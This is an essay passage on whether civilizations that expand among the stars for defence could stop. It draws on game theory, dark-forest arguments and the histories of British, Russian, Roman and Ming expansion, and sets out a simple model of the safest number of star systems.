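The economist Thomas Schelling called the most dangerous version of this problem the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side fears that the other will attack out of fear. This fear can spread even among civilizations that mostly want to be left alone.

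Suppose 20% of civilizations always claim. Another 20% are nervous, and refrain only if they think a neighbour is at least 85% likely to refrain too. The next 30% need a likelihood of two thirds, and the most relaxed 30% need only one half. Everyone knows these proportions. At most 80% can refrain, so the nervous group claims. That leaves at most 60% refraining, so the next group claims, and then the relaxed group does too, although four in five civilizations would have preferred not to claim. If only 10% always claimed and 40% were relaxed, nobody else would have had a reason to claim.

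Jervis's historical example is 1914. Armies on both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization, and each knew that the other believed it too. They soon learned from fighting against trenches and machine guns that defenders had the advantage. The navies, by contrast, prepared to receive an attack, because everyone already knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns favoured the defender. Opinions about whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in an interstellar war rest on even less evidence than the generals had, since nobody has ever fought one.

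### The dark forest

In Liu Cixin's dark forest, the same fear leads civilizations to attack each other. Naudé argues from two premises. Nobody can be certain of another civilization's intentions, partly because distance makes communication so difficult, and a weak civilization may overtake a stronger one through a burst of technical progress. In the forest metaphor, a hunter who finds an infant therefore shoots it too, even if he wants nothing from it. Reiss and Feng add that, with their very fast ships, a dangerous civilization could arise during the 100,000 years that pass outside while the crew crosses the galaxy.

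Naudé supports the conclusion with a short game. Aliens who have discovered the Earth can strike, which gives them a small gain for averting a possible attack, or wait, in which case the Earth may destroy them. Striking is better whatever the Earth would have done. But the aliens receive the gain even if the Earth would never have attacked and there was nothing to avert. Without the gain in that case, striking and waiting are equally good against a peaceful Earth, and the slightest cost or risk of striking makes waiting better. Striking is still better against a hostile Earth, so the choice depends on the odds of hostility, as it does in the Claim or Refrain game. The game also leaves out retaliation and witnesses, the main obstacles to a strike in Korhonen's case for deterrence, although Naudé notes that a strike might give away the attacker's position.

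Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, trace the danger to language. They start from the view that words get their meaning from how people use them in a shared context. Learning an unknown language takes interaction, and signals that need decades to arrive cannot provide enough of it. Two civilizations that discover each other would therefore be unable to reassure each other, and fear would push both towards the risk-dominant choice, roughly the one that is better if the other side is equally likely to do either thing. In the Claim or Refrain game, that choice is to claim, which averages 2.5 against 2 for refraining. In Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis's game, the risk-dominant choice may end in mutual destruction. This is the Hobbesian trap, named after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. They conclude that merely knowing where another civilization lives is dangerous.

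However, a perfect translation might not help much, because a civilization planning an attack would send the same friendly message as a peaceful one. Its neighbours would still have to judge it by its actions.

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulated pairs of civilizations that could attack, hide or do nothing. About a quarter of all actions were attacks when attacking carried no penalty, and very few were when it carried a moral one. In one scenario, a strong civilization might soon fall behind a weaker one. With no penalty, it always attacked. It never did if it considered attacking a tenth as bad as being destroyed, and knew that the other side felt the same and could reason about it. When it thought there was an even chance that the other side had no moral objection to attacking, it attacked in up to 23% of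 runs. The margin of error was almost 25 percentage points, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

The weaker side also hid more often when the two sides were unsure of each other's scruples, in about 30% to 50% of runs, compared with at most 8% when each side knew the other's. In the simulation, attacks arrive instantly and always destroy a weaker target completely, which removes most of the reasons a real attacker would have to hesitate.

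Steven Firth raises a more optimistic objection in a paper that Koberlein (2023) summarises in *Place Your Bets*. Firth thinks the trap arises because both sides try to avoid the worst outcome instead of seeking the best one. Aliens who had developed technology would have had to learn to cooperate, and both sides would gain a great deal from exchanging information. But cooperation within a group does not guarantee kindness to outsiders. Turchin writes in *Aliens* that humans became less violent because they learned to cooperate in larger and larger societies, yet wars between culturally dissimilar peoples have been much more likely to end in atrocity or genocide.

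### Arming a border nobody has reached

Hanson expects little trouble between quiet civilizations. Most would never come close enough to fight, and the few that spread to keep the universe natural would share a goal. But contented civilizations that expand for defence each want their own home to be safe, and that can set them against each other.

In *An Alien War Nightmare* (2022), Hanson worries about war between grabby civilizations. He estimates that they appear about once per million galaxies and that our civilization would meet one in roughly a billion years. Since distant beams cannot hit targets that move unpredictably, the side with more resources near the point of conflict would usually win, so a civilization could send material from its interior to its border in advance. If it gathered much more there than its neighbour did, the neighbour might flee or surrender without a fight.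 Hanson thinks the winner could then advance at about 2% of the speed of light, covering two billion light years in a hundred billion years, perhaps far enough to take everything.

Long before they knew anything about their eventual neighbours, civilizations would have to decide how much to fear them. This fear could lead them to send a large share of their resources outwards for hundreds of millions of years. If both sides had done this, most of those resources would be wasted.

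Hanson names five conditions that could together produce this result. Each civilization as a whole must take a long view. Moving military resources must be fast and cheap, and turning them back to civilian use must be hard. Defence must not have too great an advantage over attack. Governments must be strong enough to tax the interior and send resources to the border, but too weak to stop their own side from fleeing or surrendering when an overwhelming force arrives.

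The last two conditions are in tension. The second is plausible for any civilization that can use a star's full power, because the Sun's total output could accelerate the mass of the asteroid belt to 2% of light speed in about four years, ignoring losses and braking. The fifth is a poor fit for a contented civilization, because people who care about one particular planet have nowhere to flee to, so a rival would probably have to fight them.

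A contented civilization is unusually well placed to join an arms race. Jervis observes that the security dilemma is weaker when states have pressing needs at home, because they have to give up something they want to build weapons. The common-sense utopia has no other use for almost all of its star's light, so it could build weapons with that energy without anybody giving anything up. Its neighbours could work this out too, and might be less reassured by its contentment than it expected.

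### Ways out

A civilization can try to show that it is holding back. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that this is safe only when others can tell offensive measures from defensive ones and neither kind has the advantage. If defence is much easier, everyone builds defences, including those who plan to attack later, so building them doesn't show whether a civilization is peaceful. Between stars, a patient conqueror might have the same telescopes and scattered habitats as a civilization content with one system.

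A neighbour reveals more by leaving a nearby system empty, provided it could have taken the system. Suppose contented civilizations always leave such a system alone, and expanders claim it nine times out of ten. A watcher that began with even odds should then conclude that its neighbour is 91% likely to be contented, well above the two-thirds probability needed to justify refraining. This works only for civilizations that let others see them, so one that hides out of fear cannot show that it is harmless.

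The two could also agree on a border. *The puzzle of war* explains why there is usually a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. If a prize is worth 10 million gold pieces, the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning it, and war would cost each side 2 million, then war is worth 4 million to the stronger side and 2 million to the weaker. Both do better with any division that gives the stronger side between 4 and 8 million. For two contented civilizations the prize is only safety, and each could keep out of systems closer to the other's home. Both could work out that border from the positions of the stars, and the rule would still apply as the stars drifted.

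They might even follow such a rule without discussing it. *Identifying optimal decision making strategies* describes simulations of many kinds of encounter between humans and aliens, using a theory in which players consider how likely the other side is to choose as they do. If that likelihood is t, refraining in the Claim or Refrain game is worth 4t and claiming is worth 3 − t, so refraining is better when t is above 60%. If a lone claimant gets 5, the threshold rises to 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to treat one's own choice as evidence of somebody else's.

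The study recommends signalling complete similarity and watching for the same signal from others. But hostile civilizations would have reason to fake this signal. Hanson notes that where three expanding civilizations meet, any two could ally against the third, so each would want to seem like the others. The study also favours risk-averse rules, which in this game would mean claiming, because a claimant never gets less than 2.

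Hanson suggests that before two expanding civilizations meet, each may have received messages from dozens of the same quiet civilizations that stay at home. These messages could help by giving the two shared expectations about what will happen. He thinks the senders would be more believable if they gave something up to back their words. A quiet civilization that had left its neighbouring systems empty for millions of years would set an example that others could understand without a shared language.

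Any agreement would be easier to trust if each side could check on the other. Jervis thinks inspection can relieve immediate worries and give warning of later ones, and that breaking a large bargain into small steps limits what either side can lose at each step. Small steps would be slow between stars, but the delay would be quite tolerable. If two civilizations 10 light years apart each had ten stations and took turns removing one, waiting each time to see the other's move, they would finish in about 200 years.

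Catching a violation would be harder. If one side started building in the halfway system, the other would need at least 15 years to notice and get a probe there at half the speed of light. The agreement is safe only if nobody could build anything decisive in that time. The two sides could also run a joint station there that transmitted to both home systems, though it might fail to detect a small replicator. If the station stopped transmitting, both civilizations would find out five years later, and neither could be sure that the other had not destroyed it.

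## What happened to empires that expanded for security?

For thousands of years, human empires have guarded borders against neighbours they did not trust, and many of their rulers said they took new land only to protect what they already held. Nobody has ever had to guard a border between stars, so this history is the best evidence available of what that policy leads to, although most of these rulers also wanted other things.

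### Three rivers in South Africa

The British Empire kept growing in the first three quarters of the nineteenth century, although many of the politicians and businessmen who shaped its policy thought colonies were a burden that should at least pay their own way. In *The “Turbulent Frontier” as a Factor in British Expansion* (1960), the historian John S. Galbraith looked for the cause at the borders. A governor far from London who faced raids or a war between his neighbours could not wait months for instructions, so he annexed the troublesome district. That gave him a new border with new neighbours, and the disorder began again further out. Galbraith took his cases from India, Malaya and South Africa.

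At the start of the nineteenth century, the Cape Colony's eastern border was the Fish River, and the Xhosa, a farming and cattle-keeping people, lived beyond it. After a war in 1819, the governor, Lord Charles Somerset, tried to create a buffer zone between the Fish and the next large river, the Keiskamma, where only soldiers would live. Within ten years, Xhosa chiefs had moved back into parts of it, and colonial officials had given land in other parts to settlers.

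War came again at the end of 1834. On 10 May 1835 a later governor, Sir Benjamin D'Urban, moved the border to a third river, the Kei, and called the new land the Province of Queen Adelaide. On 19 June he justified the annexation in a letter to the colonial secretary, Lord Aberdeen, who had left office two months earlier. Aberdeen's successor, Lord Glenelg, refused the annexation in a reply on 26 December. According to *Inadvertent Expansion*, a book by the political scientist Nicholas Anderson, Glenelg thought the land worthless, and the British public was disgusted by the treatment of the Xhosa. The colony gave up the province on 5 December 1836, almost 19 months after D'Urban had annexed it without the government's approval.

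Glenelg's decision held for 11 years. After another war, the colony moved its border to the Kei again on 23 December 1847, according to South African History Online's *Territory of British Kaffraria*.

On the northern border, Britain's own subjects caused much of the trouble. From the mid-1830s thousands of Boers, farmers of mainly Dutch descent, left the colony to escape British rule, settled inland and fought with African kingdoms. Governor Sir Harry Smith followed them and annexed the country between the Orange and Vaal rivers in February 1848. By 1851 the colonial secretary wanted to abandon it, and in 1854 Britain did. In 1877 Britain annexed the Boer republic beyond the Vaal, then restored its self-government in 1881 after a revolt. It conquered both Boer republics in the war of 1899 to 1902. British ministers gave back South African land three times, and each time a later government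 or governor took it again.

### Why capitals kept what their officials seized

Anderson counted 258 territorial expansions by great powers between 1816 and 2014. In his article *Push and Pull on the Periphery*, he reports that soldiers, colonial officials, traders and explorers on the spot began nearly a quarter of them without authority from the capital.

In 1843, Major General Charles Napier conquered Sind, in what is now Pakistan, for the East India Company. He had admitted in his journal that Britain had no right to it. Parliament had declared its opposition to conquest in India in a 1784 law, and the prime minister, Robert Peel, privately called the affair disgraceful. Britain kept Sind anyway. William Gladstone, then in the cabinet, later said that abandoning it would have done more harm than keeping it.

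Anderson gives three reasons why ministers found it hard to refuse. Their officials had already spent the money and lives that conquest required. Politicians and newspapers supported their countrymen, however badly those countrymen had behaved. And ministers feared that withdrawing would make them look weak to everyone else on the border. Cecil Rhodes exploited this when he moved into what became Rhodesia in 1890. He recruited young men from influential families so that the government would feel pressure to rescue them if the expedition got into trouble.

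This account appeals to the governments involved because it makes them look like victims of their own officials. Anderson points out that the governments could have refused, and sometimes did. Soldiers could go on a rampage at the edge of an empire only because earlier rulers had deliberately built that empire.

### The hardest thing is knowing how to stop

By the early 1860s Russia had two lines of forts on the Kazakh steppe with more than 1,000 kilometres between them. Ministers wanted to join the lines and give the empire a defensible southern border. The officer Mikhail Cherniaev carried out his part of the plan by June 1864. He then argued to the general staff that Russia should break the power of Kokand, the khanate to the south, before Europeans taught it modern warfare. Armstrong and Sandberg make the same case for pre-emption, but Kokand had no prospect of conquering Russia.

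In September Cherniaev took the Kokandian city of Chimkent on his own responsibility. When the news reached St Petersburg, Dmitry Miliutin, the war minister, asked who could guarantee that Cherniaev would not take Tashkent next, and then Kokand. By then Cherniaev had attacked Tashkent, less than two weeks after taking Chimkent, and lost 16 men killed and 62 wounded.

Russia's foreign minister, Prince Alexander Gorchakov, tried to calm the other powers with a circular to Russian embassies on 21 November 1864. He argued that a settled state next to nomads has to punish their raids. If it then withdraws, they think it is weak, so it has to stay and rule them. Once they settle, they become targets for raiders further out, whom the state has to subdue as well. Gorchakov compared Russia to the United States, France in Algeria, the Dutch in their colonies and Britain in India, and wrote that the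 greatest difficulty in all these cases was knowing how to stop. He thought Russia could now stop because it had reached farmers and traders, who made better neighbours than nomads.

Seven months later Cherniaev took Tashkent, a city of 150,000 people, with fewer than 2,000 men. He had direct orders to do nothing without instructions, but a message to the front and its reply took at least two months. He said that the Emir of Bukhara was about to move on the city. Gorchakov had wanted to leave Tashkent independent, but once the emir demanded that Russia withdraw, Gorchakov wrote that it was "unthinkable to bow before the emir". Russia annexed the city in August 1866 and had troops in Samarkand two years later. It kept advancing until 1885, when a clash with Afghan troops at Panjdeh nearly led to war with Britain.

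*Russia, Khoqand, and the Search for a “Natural” Frontier, 1863–1865* (Morrison, 2014) argues that ministers had approved a plan to expand, and that Cherniaev decided only when it happened. The ministers mistakenly believed that the landscape would supply a natural border, such as a river or a mountain ridge. Miliutin had put the border on the crest of a range he had never seen. He then chose a river instead, but it was too shallow to defend, and he accepted that Russia needed both banks. Kokand's leaders tried to negotiate a border, probably in December 1864. Cherniaev proposed placing it at an inn halfway between Chimkent and Tashkent, but the talks failed, and Morrison doubts that Cherniaev was sincere.

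People in Britain accused Russia of breaking the promises in the circular. According to Hansard, the Duke of Argyll told the House of Lords in 1885 that the circular contained no promises. He said it set out principles for swallowing up disorderly neighbours and left Russia to decide which neighbours were disorderly. He thought those principles covered every advance Russia had made since. Gorchakov probably did mean to stop, as Morrison believes, but his argument for expanding would have applied equally at the next border.

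A case further east casts some doubt on fear as Russia's main motive. In 1871 Konstantin von Kaufman, the governor-general of Russian Turkestan, seized the Ili valley in western China without permission. China recovered the surrounding region and rejected a treaty that would have given Russia the mountain passes. In 1881 Russia handed most of the valley back, mainly, in Anderson's view, because China was willing to fight. If Russia had expanded out of fear, it should have valued land most where its neighbour was strongest. But it gave most of the valley back to a strong empire while keeping the land it had taken from weak khanates. This looks more like opportunism, although even a frightened state may give up land to avoid a war it could lose.

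### Guarding the road to India

Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher, with Alice Denny, made the best-known strategic argument about empire in *Africa and the Victorians* (1961), which tried to explain why Britain joined in dividing up Africa after 1880, having shown little interest in ruling most of it. Cain (1980), in *Economic Foundations of British Overseas Expansion 1815–1914*, describes their answer as an attempt to discredit economic explanations. The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, had made Egypt part of the route to India. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 to keep the canal safe after its informal influence there broke down. Robinson and Gallagher saw British leaders as reluctant to expand. In passages on The Victorian Web, they wrote that Disraeli and Salisbury had no wish to turn Egypt into another India, and that the danger of Ottoman collapse did more than anything else to set off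 the partition.

Egypt then needed protecting too. It depended on the Nile, whose main sources lie some 3,300 kilometres south of Cairo, and British planners worried that a rival could control the river from there. Britain declared a protectorate over Uganda in 1894 and another over what is now Kenya in 1895, and by 1898 it had helped Egypt reconquer Sudan. Each step was meant to protect earlier gains. Salisbury, prime minister for much of this period, recognised the absurdity of this reasoning. He told Britain's representative in Cairo that soldiers given free rein would want to garrison the Moon to protect the Earth from Mars.

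Hopkins, in *The Victorians and Africa*, rejects the first link in this chain. He argues that research published since 1961 does not support the picture of Britain intervening reluctantly because of disorder in Egypt, and that the causes lay in Britain. Egypt owed large sums to European investors, and Gladstone, the prime minister who ordered the invasion, had more than a third of his portfolio in Egyptian loans. That doesn't prove he invaded for money, but it shows why an official's talk of protecting a canal is weak evidence of his motives.

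### Did Rome conquer the world in self-defence?

Cicero boasted that Rome had won the world by defending its allies. Modern historians have argued for more than a century over how true that was. Theodor Mommsen, writing in the 1850s, thought the Romans wanted security in Italy and went to war abroad because they could not tolerate powerful neighbours. In *Roman Imperialism* (1914), Tenney Frank stressed that Roman priests could sanction a war only to redress a wrong. Maurice Holleaux argued in 1921 that Rome had no ambitions in the Greek world before 200 BC, when it attacked Macedon because it mistakenly feared that Macedon and the Seleucid king were plotting against it. Historians call this view defensive imperialism.

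Rome's conduct in Greece is the best evidence that empires expanded for security. An empire greedy for land would hardly have withdrawn three times, though Rome also came back each time. It withdrew its army in 194 BC after beating Macedon, then returned to fight the Seleucids and left again in 188. It came back to fight Macedon, broke it into four republics in 167 and withdrew again. Rome made Macedon a province only after a pretender had reunited the country, about 50 years after the first Roman invasion.

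In *War and Imperialism in Republican Rome* (1979), William Harris argued against the view that Rome expanded mainly to defend itself. Rome went to war in almost every year of the period he studied. A young aristocrat had to serve in ten campaigns before he could stand for office, and victory in war was the surest route to fame. Ordinary soldiers gained plunder and land, and rich men gained slaves. Rome took so much from Macedon that it stopped collecting its direct tax from citizens after 167 BC. Harris argued that a state with these habits could usually find a grievance to justify going to war.

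Arthur Eckstein accepted much of this in *Mediterranean Anarchy, Interstate War, and the Rise of Rome* (2006), but denied that it made Rome special. Its neighbours were just as warlike, no higher power enforced peace, and states that could not defend themselves often disappeared. Rome outdid the others mainly because it was better at turning defeated enemies into allies who supplied soldiers. He also thought the pact between Macedon and the Seleucids was real, and that Greek states had good reason to ask Rome for help. In such a system, Romans could be sincerely afraid and also want plunder.

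The Greek historian Polybius describes a Roman decision in which both defence and plunder were motives. In 264 BC the Romans debated whether to cross to Sicily and help a band of mercenaries in Messana, whose conduct many senators thought disgraceful. They feared that Carthage would take the island and surround Italy. The senate could not decide, so the consuls took the question to the people and spoke of both the danger and the plunder each man could expect. Some of those who decided may have wanted security, while others may have used it as an excuse.

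Rome's last war with Carthage is a clearer and uglier example of attacking out of fear of a future threat. In 149 BC the Carthaginians surrendered their weapons, including some 200,000 sets of armour, in the hope of peace. The Romans then ordered them to abandon their city and move inland, and destroyed the city when they refused. Carthage could not have threatened Rome for decades, but Cato the Elder had been warning for years that it was growing rich again.

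Harris and Eckstein disagree about what would have happened if Rome had stayed in Italy. On Harris's account, Rome could probably have stopped expanding much sooner and still been safe. On Eckstein's, it might have fallen to a neighbour that expanded instead. Neither view can be tested directly, and the other Italian cities that stayed small are poor evidence, because it was usually Rome that absorbed them.

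### Empires that held back

Some rulers did stop, or agreed to leave the land between them alone. The table shows how long that lasted.

| Restraint | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Augustus's advice to keep the Roman Empire within its borders | AD 14 to 43 | Claudius, an insecure new emperor, invaded Britain |
| Hadrian's withdrawal from Mesopotamia | 117 to the 190s | Septimius Severus annexed the northern part |
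| Hadrian's border in northern Britain | 122 to about 142 | His successor moved it about 160 kilometres north |
| End of the Ming court's ocean voyages | From 1433 | The court never resumed them |
| Afghanistan as a buffer between Russia and British India | 1880 to 1979 | Soviet troops invaded to control a failing communist government |
| Siam (now Thailand) as a buffer between British and French colonies | 1896 to 1941 | Japan invaded |

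Augustus had conquered more than almost any Roman before him, but he lost three legions in a German forest in AD 9. He left written advice against further expansion, and Tacitus wondered whether he did so out of fear, or out of jealousy of his successors. The geographer Strabo, writing at about this time, explained that Rome left Britain alone because the Britons were too weak to be a danger and a garrison would cost more than they would pay in tax. A power content with its territory would reason the same way, and nothing about Britain had made this reasoning false by the time Claudius invaded. He invaded because he needed a military victory to strengthen his hold on the throne.

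Hadrian's successor moved Rome's border in Britain north of Hadrian's Wall, but the army gave up the new line after about 20 years and returned to the Wall, which remained the border for most of the next 250 years. In the second century the historian Appian saw envoys of poor peoples beyond the frontier offer to become Roman subjects, and the emperor refused them because they would be of no use to him.

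Severus defended his annexation of northern Mesopotamia as a shield for Syria. Cassius Dio, a senator at the time, thought it had instead brought Rome up against new peoples and drawn it into their wars, while the province yielded very little and used up vast sums. Galbraith described the same pattern some 1,700 years later.

China's Ming dynasty sent fleets as far as East Africa between 1405 and 1433, the first with more than 27,000 men. They went mainly to display the emperor's power and bring back tribute, so the end of the voyages is weak evidence about expansion for security. The court stopped them because they were expensive, officials disliked the eunuchs who ran them, and the Mongols in the north were a more pressing danger. It could do so because it controlled the whole enterprise. The dynasty's restraint on land is more relevant. Its founder told his descendants not to invade 15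 listed countries, including Vietnam. His son conquered Vietnam in 1407, nine years after the founder's death, and Chinese forces fought rebels there for 20 years before withdrawing.

Afghanistan became a buffer after Britain had invaded it twice and found it too costly to hold. From 1880 Britain controlled its foreign relations and left it to govern itself. In 1895 Britain and Russia gave it a strip of mountains, in places only about 15 kilometres wide, so that their empires would not touch. Britain left India in 1947, but the buffer lasted until 1979. Siam, another buffer, fared worse. Britain and France agreed in 1896 to keep their troops out of its central valley, but both kept taking land around the edges until 1909. The agreement also didn't stop Japan, which had never signed it, from later sending in troops.

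Not all buffers lasted this long. Tanisha Fazal, cited in Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion*, argues that rivals have strong incentives to take over the states between them, since each fears the other will do so first. Afghanistan and Siam survived partly because the rivals on either side had strong reasons to avoid a war, and partly because each state had its own government that could resist. An empty star system used as a buffer would have no inhabitants to resist a takeover.

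### Would the same thing happen between stars?

Slow messages made it hard for empires to control distant officials, and the delays between stars would be much longer. In 1850 a letter from St Petersburg to the Amur River, on the Chinese border, took at least five months to bring back a reply. A reply from the nearest star would take about 20 times as long. In 1878 Britain's colonial secretary complained about an official in southern Africa, saying he could not "really control him without a telegraph". Anderson finds that the telegraph greatly reduced unauthorised expansion but did not end it. Japanese officers who had the telegraph still seized Manchuria in the early 1930s against their government's wishes. A civilization spread across several stars could not make a similar improvement, because no signal can travel faster than radio.

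Outposts would also control most of the news from their region, as Cherniaev did. But Cherniaev wanted medals, and was afraid that a superior would arrive and share the credit for Tashkent. A simple machine with fixed instructions might misread its orders, but it has no career to advance, so it would have no reason to exaggerate a threat to get permission to attack. The pressures that made ministers keep conquests would be weaker too, because no families in the capital would demand the rescue of a station with nobody aboard. These advantages depend on sending machines. Settlers could become a source of disorder themselves, as the Boers did when they left the Cape.

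The problem of unruly neighbours may not exist between star systems. Gorchakov argued that every newly conquered people faces raiders further out, which drives the border forward. If the next system is empty, nobody is there to raid the outpost, so a civilization expanding for defence would have to fear somebody who might arrive one day. But Russia, Britain and Rome also feared future rivals, and a commander could not conclude from empty land beyond the border that nobody was coming.

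Empires also caused some frontier disorder themselves, which makes it less certain that empty systems would stay quiet. Simpson (2021), in *Borders*, a chapter of *The Frontier in British India*, describes British officials in India in the 1860s and 1870s who redrew boundaries, often against orders from above. The book argues that they "did not merely suffer 'turbulent' frontiers" but worked to create and sustain them. In a passage reprinted by the International Churchill Society (2013), the young Winston Churchill described how the British had once been content to hold the mountain line on India's north-west frontier, then decided that they must hold the passes too. That led to more forts, roads and annexations.

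Trade, plunder and glory are the motives for empire least likely to apply to a civilization that wants only one star system. In September 1873 Sir Andrew Clarke, the governor in Malaya, received the instructions that *Britain's Intervention in Malaya* examines. He wanted to end fighting that had disrupted the tin trade, and within four months he had made the chiefs of Perak sign an agreement to accept a British adviser, called a Resident. According to Barlow, Residents later went to Selangor, Negeri Sembilan and Pahang as well. One of the first Residents had to give up an interest in mining concessions before he took the job. Ore would not be worth shipping across light years to a civilization that already has enough. If greed was the main cause of expansion on Earth, as Harris and Hopkins think, a contented civilization should expand much less than empires did.

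However, the main restraint on empires would also be missing. British ministers resisted annexations because taxpayers had to pay for garrisons, and Miliutin and Gorchakov warned that each conquest lengthened Russia's borders and weakened the country. A civilization with most of a star's light to spare would not face the same budget constraint. Its buffer would also grow with the cube of its radius, while an empire's land grows only with the square.

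None of these empires had satiable values, so none shows what a satisfied state would do. All of them taxed their subjects, rewarded victorious generals and competed with rivals for prestige. Historians can't separate those motives from fear to tell how much expansion fear alone would have caused. The records also underreport restraint. Anderson notes that when an official seized land and the capital refused to keep it, historians often treated the episode as if nothing had happened. A count of expansions misses those refusals, as well as the states that were content to stay at home and so went unrecorded.

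## Can an expansion made for defence stop?

Unlike an empire, a contented civilization would not have to stop expanding to save money. If it stops at ten or a thousand systems, it is most likely because the systems it already holds have become a danger to it.

### The safest size

An invented model shows how this could work. Suppose a civilization holds n systems, counting its home. Outsiders expose it to a yearly risk of ruin of a/n, which falls as it claims more systems. Its own people and outposts add a yearly risk of b for each system it holds. The total is

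a/n + bn,

which is lowest when n = √(a/b). If a is 10^-6 and b is 10^-10, the safest size is 100 systems. Neither number rests on any evidence.

| Systems held | Yearly risk from outsiders | Yearly risk from its own side | Chance of lasting ten million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-6 | 10^-10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10 | 10^-7 | 10^-9 | 36% |
| 100 | 10^-8 | 10^-8 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 10^-9 | 10^-7 | 36% |
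| 10,000 | 10^-10 | 10^-6 | 1 in 22,000 |

With 10,000 systems, the civilization would be no safer than if it had never left home. If b were as large as a, it would be safest with only one system.

The civilization would not need to find the exact best size. With 50 systems or 200, its total risk would be only 25% higher than with 100. If it accepted a yearly risk of one in ten million, it could stop at 11 systems.

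The answer depends on how the risks from outsiders and from the civilization's own side change with size. The warning a buffer zone gives grows with its radius, and so with the cube root of the number of systems. If the risk from outsiders fell only as fast as that warning grew, the safest size would be about 440 systems, and the chance of lasting ten million years would be 17% instead of 82%. If outposts might also fight one another, so that the risk from the civilization's own side grew with the square of their number, the safest size would be about 17 systems.

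The civilization has a reason to stop expanding only while its outposts are dangerous. If it made them a hundred times more reliable, cutting b to 10^-12, the safest size would rise from 100 systems to 1,000. Simple probes with fixed, error-checked instructions make a small expansion safer but also weaken the reason to keep it small.

### A neighbour that keeps growing

The risk from outsiders won't stay constant if one of them is growing. Suppose a rival's growth multiplies a by 100, to 10^-4. The safest size becomes 1,000 systems, and the lowest possible risk rises tenfold. If the civilization stayed at 100 systems, its yearly risk would be about one in a million, the same as before it left home.

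A race between two contented civilizations could still end. Suppose the danger to each is proportional to the number of systems the other holds, and both begin with 100 systems, the safest size for each. If one expands to 200, the other's safest size rises only to 141. The first would then be safer if it gave up some systems, so it has no reason to expand further.

The race might not end if danger grew with the square of the neighbour's holdings, as fighting strength does in the Lanchester equations that Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer used. Each civilization's safest size would then be a fixed multiple of the other's. If that multiple were 1.1, each would want 10% more systems than its neighbour, and neither could stop. A neighbour with unbounded values would keep growing whether or not danger grew this way.

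A civilization's size can therefore be stable in three senses. Its members may not want it to grow, it may not need to grow, or nobody may be able to force it to grow. Any of these can hold without the others.

### No wish to grow

*Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) contrasts two ways an advanced civilization might develop. An "empire-state" spreads among the stars and uses whatever it reaches. A "city-state" tries to make the best use of its home system and perhaps a few neighbouring ones, and it might bring material home from those neighbours instead of settling them. It limits its expansion because delays and noise in communication make a spread-out civilization less efficient.

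He thinks the urge to spread is a product of natural selection. Minds that no longer reproduce biologically, such as people who have copied themselves into computers, would have no genes to pass on and no rival species to crowd out, so he expects the urge to fade. They would still watch the galaxy closely with tiny probes, much as ancient Greek cities kept scouts and agents abroad. He also argues that large military and colonizing forces are a temptation to tyrants, and this danger would be part of b in the model above.

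This is a good argument against expansion out of habit or ambition, but it does not address expansion out of fear. Ćirković defines advanced civilizations as already immune to nearly every threat to their existence, so he assumes away the reason for defensive expansion. His Greek example also counts against him, since Macedon defeated Athens and Thebes in 338 BC and ended the independence of most Greek cities. He admits that history is his weakest evidence. In his later defence of space colonization, he warned that other species would take the galaxy if humans stayed at home.

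Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, suggest a different way a civilization could lose the wish to grow. They start from research on cities, which found that output and energy use rise faster than population, roughly as population to the power 1.2. An equation based on this pattern predicts infinite demand within a finite time unless an innovation resets the process. The resets must come more often as the population grows. With a thousand times as many people, the interval between them is a quarter as long.

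Wong and Bartlett think that a planet linked by computer networks may behave like one enormous city. Its civilization would eventually miss a reset and collapse, unless it saw the danger in time and put stability ahead of growth. After this change, which they call a "homeostatic awakening", expansion into space would no longer be a goal. Their examples of smaller awakenings include the ban on chemicals that destroy ozone, the moratorium on whaling, and the fall in the world's nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 to under 14,000.

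According to the paper that proposed the burnout hypothesis, there is no evidence for it yet, and cities may be peculiar to life on Earth. It is also unclear whether the hypothesis would apply between stars, because the growth it describes comes from people being in constant contact, which light years of distance would prevent. Settling other systems might even be a way to avoid burnout. A society can give up a kind of growth and still be afraid. The United States and Russia dismantled most of their nuclear warheads, but each kept enough to destroy the other.

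Even if most of a civilization loses the wish to grow, some of its members may keep it. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), Jim Buhler argues that values which favour expansion will come to control most of space, because those who hold them claim more of it. This selection happens both within a civilization, where the members most inclined to expand end up with the most resources, and between civilizations, where the most expansionist end up with the most territory. Buhler thinks selection within a civilization is much stronger, because there is more variety to select from, unless the civilization fixes its values before the competition starts.

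Suppose 999 civilizations each stop at 100 systems, and one goes on to take 1% of the galaxy's hundred billion. That one would hold 99.99% of all settled systems. A reader of Centauri Dreams made the same objection to Ćirković's city-states, pointing out that a single exception would take over the galaxy. A contented civilization should therefore expect any neighbour it has to be an expansionist one, though this doesn't show that the contented civilization will change its own mind.

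Buhler is confident about the direction of the effect but unsure of its strength. He takes seriously an argument that civilizations with modest values might colonize quickly at first, so as not to fall behind, and pursue their real goals later. Selection would then have little effect on values, because all civilizations would expand at a similar rate. But to keep its values this way, a contented civilization would have to give up on stopping. One commenter thought the effect within a civilization was fairly weak, because selection needs many different groups competing for a long time. A few outposts run from home would not meet those conditions.

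It therefore matters whether a minority could leave. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that a ship carrying 10,000 people at 5% of light speed would take 6.9 × 10^24 joules. In the common-sense utopia, where each person uses a million watts, 10,000 people would have to save all their energy for 22 million years to launch it. But they could save enough to send a 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed in less than two hours. Modest energy use can therefore make it nearly impossible for dissenters to leave in person, but a civilization would have to control every launcher to stop them from sending machines.

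The civilization would also have to limit the number of its own probes. Ivliev thinks interstellar expansion is so useful, and takes so few resources, that not every civilization would refuse it. He describes his quiet probes as "bounded growth", but expects there to be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years. If 10,000 probes each build two more, and all their descendants do the same, the total passes a billion after about 16 generations. Building slowly only delays this. The number stays bounded only if somebody sets a limit and the probes keep to it.

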